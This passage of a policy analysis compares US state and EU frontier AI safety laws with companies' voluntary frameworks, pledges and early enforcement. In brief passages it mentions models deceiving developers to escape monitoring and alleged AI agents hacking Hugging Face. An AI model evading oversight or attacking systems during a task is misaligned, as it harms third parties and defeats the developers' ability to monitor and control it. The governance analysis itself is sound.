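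California and Illinois require a framework to cover the same ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer decides what to say about each. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called this a "very light-touch approach" because the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures. However, a developer must follow the framework it publishes.

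SB 53 also lets a developer put the required information about a new model in its system card, the technical report that many labs already publish with a release, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large developers must summarise in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved.

Other duties have little to do with publishing. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. New York and Illinois require them to register with the state, and Illinois charges them for the cost of administering the law.

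### How well companies kept their White House pledges

Finding out what companies promised is easier than finding out what they did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The pledge to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators covering cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company scored a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and settled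 the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 per cent. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, and averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten averaged 41.

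Companies did worst on securing model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and 11 companies met none. The other two, Amazon and Google, must have met one each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent. The paper's abstract also gives 17 per cent, but its results section gives 22.9 per cent, which does not match the company scores.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92 per cent. But half of them made no audio or image models, so many met those indicators without doing anything.

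A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the signatories also train few models of their own. But the scores may also be too generous, since they rely on what companies published about themselves. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. The study is better evidence of what companies did than their pledges are, but much weaker evidence than an inspection would be. It stops a year before SB 53 took effect, so some companies may have improved in the meantime.

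### Each duty compared with earlier practice

The table compares the laws' main duties with what developers did before them. The entries for the end of 2024 come from Wang and colleagues.

| Duty | Who already did it, and when | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024), nine others by December 2025 | Six Seoul signatories as of December 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI |
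| Report on each new model | All 16 White House signatories described what their main model could do (end of 2024) | OpenAI did not report appropriate uses, and Apple did not report inappropriate ones (end of 2024) |
| Incident reports to a deadline | No shared practice | No company-by-company record |
| Whistleblower protection | No shared practice | No company-by-company record |
| Security of model weights | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in large part, Amazon and Google to a lesser extent (end of 2024) | The other 11 signatories, including Meta and Nvidia, showed no public evidence (end of 2024) |
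| Outside evaluation | OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the US government access for testing (end of 2024); Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026 | The other 14 White House signatories had no such agreement at the end of 2024 |
| Yearly compliance audit | Anthropic promised an outside review (October 2024) | Little public sign of completed audits by any developer |
| Penalty for breaking a framework | None, since frameworks were voluntary | All developers |

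Frameworks and model reports are the clearest cases of codification. Developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had both documents when SB 53 took effect, and only needed to check that they covered everything the law required. The companies still had some gaps to fill. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to state a model's intended uses. OpenAI, the highest scorer, failed five indicators at the end of 2024, and one of them was close to this requirement.

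The gap was larger in what the reports said about testing. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. SB 53 requires a company to summarise its risk assessments but does not specify how thorough they must be. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that a company could comply with a framework admitting that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks. That is probably an extreme case, since such a framework would embarrass a large company, but the group is right that the law sets no minimum.

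The duty to report incidents was new, because neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for telling a government about an accident. However, SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The EU Code covers more kinds of harm, and gives a company two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

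Neither set of commitments covered whistleblower protection, though Anthropic included it in a model framework it offered to legislators. California already protected employees who reported that their employer was breaking the law. SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if no law forbids what the company is doing. But the new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees who notice the same danger would have to rely on the older law.

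The state laws require less on security and outside evaluation than the companies had promised. In 2023 the companies told the White House they would protect their model weights and have outsiders test their models. SB 53 requires them only to describe how they approach both, so a developer that uses no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

Every law introduced new penalties, but their size differs greatly. A developer with annual turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million under the AI Act, while California could fine the same company at most $1 million per violation.

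### Frameworks that followed a government request

SB 53's findings state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use of frameworks as an industry best practice. The frameworks were voluntary in that no American law required them. But only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Google DeepMind did so four days before it. The other nine of the twelve frameworks METR compared came later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline set in Seoul.

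At the time of the Seoul summit, the EU was about to adopt the AI Act and California's legislature was considering SB 1047, so it is impossible to tell from the dates how many of the nine were responding only to the summit.

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the best evidence that at least one developer acted without a specific government request, because the White House commitments two months earlier did not include thresholds or a promise to pause. Most other developers published their policies after governments had asked for them, so SB 53 codified a practice that governments had helped to spread.

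OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements on government testing in 2024. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model could find software vulnerabilities. The White House was then considering an executive order on testing models before release, and a senior official spoke of releasing them only once they had been "proven safe". The order issued in June made the testing voluntary.

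### What legislators removed

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, was much more demanding than the laws that followed it. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether their customers planned to train a large model.

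| Provision | Where it appeared | What the enacted state laws do |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | Do not require it |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | SB 1047, RAISE as first passed | Do not include it |
| Independent audit | SB 1047, a draft of SB 53, an early version of RAISE | Only Illinois requires it |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | SB 1047, a draft of SB 53 | California and Illinois protect employees only |
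| Top penalty | SB 1047: 30% of the cost of the computing used in training; draft of SB 53: $10 million; RAISE as first passed: $30 million | $1 million in California, $3 million in New York and Illinois |

The shutdown duty was among the most controversial provisions. Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics argued it was technically infeasible and would hold back open models. Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer has no obvious way to switch off their copies. None of the later state bills that CSIS examined includes the duty.

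In his veto message, Governor Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing. The complaint about size doesn't explain the veto well, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. But SB 53 required less of developers, and by then he had a report from his own experts to support it.

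The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes legislators then made to SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. They dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They narrowed some incident categories to cover only incidents that actually cause harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers would also no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators changed it further, although some groups may not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic, unions and AI safety groups supported it.

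New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Those are also the maximum penalties under SB 1047 for a model that cost $100 million to train.

Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards. The final act has no ban on deployment, and it also drops an audit duty and whistleblower protections that appeared in early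 versions.

The New York legislature's failed attempt to ban deployment of unreasonably risky models counts against the view that these laws simply wrote down what companies had agreed to do. At Seoul, the companies had already promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. CSIS notes that Anthropic acted consistently with that promise when it restricted Mythos, but that no authority could have made it do so. The New York bill would have made a similar promise binding. However, each company set its own threshold at Seoul, while under the bill a court could have decided what counted as an unreasonable risk. Companies may have been willing to keep the promise but unwilling to let someone else judge whether they had.

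### Whether a bill has to mirror industry practice to pass

CSIS concludes from its comparison that the strictest state bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law." It also suggests that SB 53 had a lock-in effect, with other states moving quickly towards the version that had already passed.

The history of the bills gives some support to the view that AI safety law only codifies what labs already do. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53, a less demanding bill by the same senator. New York's RAISE Act lost the provisions that went furthest beyond company practice and kept those that matched it. In both states, the changes followed objections from the industry.

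But the comparison covers only six state bills, and legislators copied much of the text from one another, so the cases are far from independent. The Michigan and Massachusetts bills were still pending when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026. The stricter bills also did better than CSIS's summary implies. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and New York's passed the original RAISE Act, but each state's governor refused to accept the bill as written. The evidence that demanding bills fail therefore comes largely from the decisions of two governors, both under heavy pressure from the industry, and another governor might have signed.

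CSIS is also using a fairly narrow idea of industry practice. The enacted laws resemble the documents that leading companies published, but they are weaker than what those companies pledged on deployment and outside testing. On incident deadlines and whistleblowers, they are stronger than anything the companies had jointly agreed to. It is therefore more accurate to say that the bills that passed mainly required disclosure. They looked like existing practice because many companies were already disclosing a good deal, but a disclosure duty is also easier for a governor to defend because it does not stop a company from releasing anything.

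### Illinois's audits and the EU's outside evaluations

Illinois is the main exception among the states. SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, which had also opposed legislation in California, argued that an audit was premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Their support makes the bill's passage less surprising, but neither California nor New York had required the two companies to accept an audit.

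The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law and any other material it reasonably needs. It then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures from the rules, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also get a redacted copy, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that they have no explicit right to see the unredacted version.

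The audit tests whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. If a framework commits the company to testing each model for a certain capability before release, the auditor can ask for the test records. But a line such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which the NYU Stern Center quotes, gives the auditor nothing to check. A company could therefore make its audit easier by writing a vaguer framework. Still, the audit requirement moves the law from what companies publish towards what they do, much as the 2013 rule on offshore drilling did. In offshore drilling, outside audits followed the first rule by about three years. Illinois added its audit about nine months after California passed SB 53, although the first audits are not due until more than a year later.

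There is little evidence that labs were already commissioning audits of this kind. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, and acknowledged that nobody had done this for such a policy before. The testing agreements with the US government covered what models could do, not whether a company had followed its procedures. The opponents' complaint about the lack of auditors and methods also suggests that few companies, if any, were buying such audits. Latham & Watkins advises developers to start looking for auditors early, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no auditing experience. On present evidence, the Illinois audit goes beyond what even the leading firms were doing, though at least one had promised something similar.

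The EU's rules on outside evaluation are a more limited exception. The AI Act makes outside evaluation of models optional, but the Code requires it of companies that sign. During the drafting, companies said that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, replied that they should not "grade their own homework". The final text lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the company cannot find suitable experts. Because these experts are scarce, companies could use the second exemption often, at least in the early years.

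The Code also covers more risks than the state laws, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. But a 2025 study by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cited by CSIS, found that companies' published frameworks already matched much of the safety chapter. The EU's requirements go furthest beyond what labs were already doing on who must carry out evaluations and on the range of harms covered.

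Congress could still override Illinois's audit requirement before anyone carries out an audit. A bipartisan discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, but it would also require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors.

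## How a safety framework changes once the law enforces it

Until 2026, an American developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Developers might therefore respond to the law by following their frameworks or by putting weaker commitments in them.

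### Why the law lets developers write their own plans

SB 53 is management-based regulation, like the offshore safety rule of 2010. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, sets out the theory, classifying rules by when a government intervenes in a firm's work. A government can tell firms which equipment to use, as Congress did with train brakes, or set a result they must reach, as OSHA did when it limited vinyl chloride to one part per million. Management-based regulation applies earlier than either, while the firm is still planning. American meat plants, for example, must identify the points where contamination could occur and keep records of how they control them.

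Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach suits industries where firms differ too much for one prescription to fit them all and where the government cannot easily measure the result it wants. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, because no one can directly measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. It fits the first less well, since a few developers build broadly similar systems. But their methods change so quickly that a safeguard written into a statute could soon be out of date.

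*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, gives a similar explanation. The law lets developers design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, and government bodies are supposed to check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later legislation. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

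The main weakness of the approach is that a government that knows too little to write the rules may also know too little to judge the plans. A firm could then satisfy the law with a plan that does not change its practices.

### Two predictions about enforced promises

Supporters of enforcement expect it to make companies' promises credible. A company under competitive pressure would find it harder to drop a precaution quietly, and its rivals would have less reason to fear that it will. Sceptics expect companies to protect themselves by promising less, or by writing so vaguely that nobody can prove a breach.

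Both can happen at once. Suppose a developer gains public trust worth $3 million by promising an outside test before each release, and would lose $2.5 million in reputation by breaking the promise. The table shows what the developer does if the state adds a $1 million fine for every breach.

| Cost of keeping the promise | Without a fine | With the fine |
|---|---|---|
| $2.8 million | Makes the promise and breaks it | Makes the promise and keeps it |
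| $4 million | Makes the promise and breaks it | Does not make the promise |

Without the fine, breaking either promise is cheaper than keeping it. The fine raises the cost of a breach to $3.5 million, so the developer keeps the cheaper promise. It withdraws the expensive one, because keeping or breaking that promise would now cost more than the $3 million the promise brings in.

The public loses less from this than it may seem, because the developer was never going to keep the expensive promise. But critics lose a published standard they could have held the developer to. The developer could also write that it "may" arrange an outside test, which would keep some of the trust and avoid the fine.

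### Pollution plans and Responsible Care

The best evidence that compulsory planning changes what firms do comes from laws on toxic chemicals. By the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to write plans for preventing pollution. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those in the 14 states with plants elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent more than the others. They were also more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. The difference faded after about six years, perhaps because the plants made the cheapest improvements first.

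Bennear's data on releases come from the plants' own reports, and a plant had to report a chemical only if it used more than a set amount. A plant whose use fell just below that amount would seem to have cut its releases to zero. In a later study, Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts, which had one of the best-known planning laws.

Massachusetts required factories to write a plan but, unlike SB 53, did not require them to carry it out, so a factory risked nothing by writing an ambitious one. Bennear's results support the idea that planning helps firms find improvements they had overlooked, but cannot show whether firms would write equally good plans if the state could fine them for falling short.

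The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a test case for whether companies keep safety promises without penalties. The industry's trade association launched it in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and informing nearby residents. But the association did not require outside checks at the time and had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

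In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using government data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, and after it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some firms join for the reputation without doing the work.

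Other differences between members and non-members could have slowed the members down. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study covering 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

These studies are fairly strong evidence against relying on frameworks that nobody enforces. They are weaker evidence for enforcing a framework that the firm writes itself, since none of them tested that. The closest example is probably offshore drilling, where the share of companies meeting the voluntary standard was reportedly falling before it became law. But the oil industry's association had written that standard, so a single operator could not rewrite it to suit itself.

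### Three companies' frameworks before and after January 2026

The three developers with the oldest frameworks have all published a new version or an additional document since SB 53 took effect.

| Company | Last version before SB 53 took effect | Since then | Main additions | What became weaker or more conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026), now 3.4 (July 2026) | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | The promise to pause, and security for future models |
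| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Lower capability thresholds and stronger security | When the company reassesses an updated model |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | A separate Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control | No clear change to the older framework |

#### Anthropic

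Anthropic made the largest change. Its October 2024 policy included a commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, as GovAI notes, and separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". These recommendations now include security at about the fourth of the five levels that the research organisation RAND uses to grade the protection of model weights.

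Under an appendix, Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its rivals and cover models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. It says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, which commits it to very little.

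This is close to the white knight clause that Campos criticised in 2023. Rivals' behaviour now largely determines whether Anthropic has any commitment at all.

Anthropic did not cite fear of legal penalties among its reasons for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development in February 2026. The company found its capability thresholds ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge while slower studies remained inconclusive. It thought the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's judgement that the top level of security is "currently not possible". It also complained that governments had moved slowly and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted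 in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

By Anthropic's account, it promised less because the law did too little to bind its rivals. Fear of fines could also explain the change, since version 3.0 came out less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect and a company would be unlikely to advertise such a fear. But Anthropic had started loosening its policy before California passed the law. In October 2024 it replaced several exact testing requirements with general ones, and in May 2025 it decided that its current security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. This history makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible, though it also suggests that some of the loosening had nothing to do with rivals.

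The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought it better to do so openly than to break them silently later. People also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* denied that the old policy had always depended on other companies, and said that Anthropic had clearly presented it as unconditional.

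Anthropic also added duties. It now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Outside experts must review a report on a highly capable model if Anthropic has redacted too much for readers to judge the conclusions. According to GovAI, the company did not weaken any existing safeguard. It did give up promises about future models, which would probably have been the most burdensome to keep.

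#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's changes went mostly in the other direction. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) treated the risk of a model undermining human control as exploratory and set no conditions for accepting it. The 2026 version sets a threshold for that risk and requires periodic assessments, which also cover risky internal uses of the model. It adds a lower threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that would be significant but not severe. It also adds a security level with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

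In 2025 the company wrote that it would deem the risk from a dangerous model acceptable "if, for example" certain conditions held, which left it free to use others. In 2026 it deleted "for example". But one condition is still that the company judges its security adequate, which it can do by comparing itself with developers of similar models. Both versions also allow it to count a release as less risky if a rival's equally capable model has weak safeguards, so this dependence on rivals predates the law.

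Google DeepMind loosened at least one rule in its framework. Under the 2025 version, it reassessed an updated model if the model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Now it does so only if it also believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. This could avoid pointless work on minor updates, but it gives the company another judgement to make before a full assessment begins.

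The new version has a one-paragraph section on governance, which SB 53 requires frameworks to cover. The section says that responsibilities are "clearly defined" but doesn't name who holds them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent comparison of the two versions, calls the section thin but concludes that the update improved the framework overall. The section is the best example in these documents of a company apparently doing just enough to cover a legally required topic.

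#### OpenAI

OpenAI left its voluntary framework in place and wrote a second one for regulators. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 May that the new document shows how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It said the older framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. The voluntary framework tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. The legal one has risk tiers for the four risks that the EU Code specifies: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025, so the European rules seem to have brought a version of it back.

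In the same April 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both OpenAI's condition about rivals and Google DeepMind's predate the American law.

#### Separate documents for the law and for everything else

Anthropic has also split its commitments, describing the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and dealing with SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". Neither prediction covered this. If only the compliance document is enforceable, a company can keep ambitious language in its voluntary policy without risking a fine and write the legal document more carefully.

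Courts may not accept a separation between a lab's voluntary safety policy and the framework the law requires. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a voluntary policy on the same subject could arguably qualify. No court has decided the question.

Three companies over a few months are too small a sample to show what the law caused, especially since competition, politics and the models were also changing. The framework versions give some support to the worry about weaker promises at Anthropic, and rather less at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Legal requirements widened the range of subjects covered in OpenAI's framework and probably in Google DeepMind's. But the laws mostly require companies to cover a subject, which is easier than making a firm commitment about it.

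### How good the best practices are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks shortly before SB 53 took effect. Campos was one of the researchers, most of whom worked at SaferAI, a research organisation that rates developers' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a supporting quotation and a suggested improvement with each of the 780 scores.

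Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice in the industry on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Composite of all best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
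| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A law that codified the composite, requiring every company to match the best existing commitment on each point, would triple the median score, and even Anthropic would have to improve by 20 percentage points. Such a law would require much more than the enacted ones do, but no company could reasonably call any single requirement impossible, since at least one competitor would already have promised to meet it. Meeting all of them together might be much harder.

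But the result would still cover only a little over half of what the researchers were looking for. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was Campos's main complaint in 2023. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody has thought of yet. A legislature would have almost no good practice to codify on these points, so it would have to take its standard from another industry or invent one.

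The scores are low partly because of the standard chosen. Nuclear and aviation regulators have had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A critic could also doubt that a reactor's failure rate is a sensible model for AI. The scores measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. These problems matter less when comparing companies with one another.

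The study also shows that frameworks were vague before anyone could enforce them. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and some had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Vague wording in a 2026 framework is therefore only weak evidence of the law's effect. Scoring the 2026 versions on the same 65 criteria would be a much better test of that effect.

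### Enforcement up to December 2026

There is no public sign that California has fined any developer under SB 53. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

The most specific public accusation under SB 53 comes from the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) report the group's claim that OpenAI broke the law at least three times. In its legal framework, OpenAI says it will assign each new model a tier from one to three in each of the four risk areas. It published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

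OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had instead published tests of these models under its voluntary framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. Those tests cover some of the same risks, but the voluntary framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. If the accusation is right, the size of the penalty would depend on what a court counts as a violation, which Stelling and colleagues note is legally unclear. The maximum would be $3 million if the court counts the three releases, or $12 million if it counts the twelve missing tiers.

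The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI had promised something precise. Fining OpenAI would make such promises more credible, but like Illinois's audits, it would also give other companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A legal minimum for what a framework must contain would reduce this problem, because a vague one would no longer be the safe choice.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

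California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its AI agents' attack on the platform Hugging Face in July. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than any AI law. The suit was not brought under SB 53.

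California could still use SB 53 to support its case. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, and it isn't clear from the caption whether California will argue that OpenAI breached SB 53. The complaint's introduction instead alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments, and endangered people by testing models without adequate safeguards when it knew they were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which closely resembles a breach of the SB 53 duty to follow a published framework.

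The state had practical reasons to use laws other than SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state had said the July attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. In addition, the penalties in SB 53 are fines, whereas a court that finds a public nuisance can order the company to end it. The Unfair Competition Law caps fines at $2,500 per violation, but there can be a great many violations.

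The state is also having trouble checking what OpenAI tells it. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the accusation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI may dispute this in court. If the accusation is accurate, even a state that can demand documents struggled to get the evidence that Ziosi and colleagues expect governments to use to verify companies' claims.

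If California wins on the argument about misleading statements, separating voluntary promises from legal ones will protect companies less than they may hope, because a public assurance could expose a company to a lawsuit whichever document it appears in. That risk would make voluntary frameworks more credible, but it would also give companies a reason to weaken them.

Four days before the state sued, several advocacy groups brought a private case under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on what the companies and their executives have said about the dangers of AI. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that things go very badly,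 and a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A company's lawyers could easily conclude that frank statements about risk will be used against it in court. But a company that sells shares to the public can't remove all such statements, because it has to disclose the main risks to its business.

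## Developers that do least, and whether these laws reach them

The most specific accusation under SB 53 so far concerns OpenAI, which came second of nine companies in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from seven outside experts. The companies near the bottom of that index have attracted less legal attention. The worry about them has three parts:

- The law follows the leading developers' practice.
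- The greatest avoidable risk comes from developers that do less.
- Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that does little can write a weak one.

If all three are true, the law does least about the developers where it could help most.

The law mostly follows the leading labs on published frameworks and model reports, but much less on incident deadlines or Illinois's audits. A law that follows the leaders can still be useful against holdouts. The American coupler act also followed what some railways were already doing, and it forced the others to change because it specified the equipment and anyone could see whether a car had it. A framework law neither specifies the safety measures nor makes compliance that easy to check, so its usefulness against holdouts depends mainly on where the risk lies and how weak a framework can be.

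### Whether the holdouts are the most dangerous developers

The companies differ widely. The table shows the index's overall scores, on a scale up to 4.3, and two of its six component grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 0.88 | F | D− |
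| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

These grades partly measure openness. The experts relied on public documents and a survey that xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Companies also earn credit in the index for answering the survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. A company could therefore score badly while taking more care than outsiders can see, though this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

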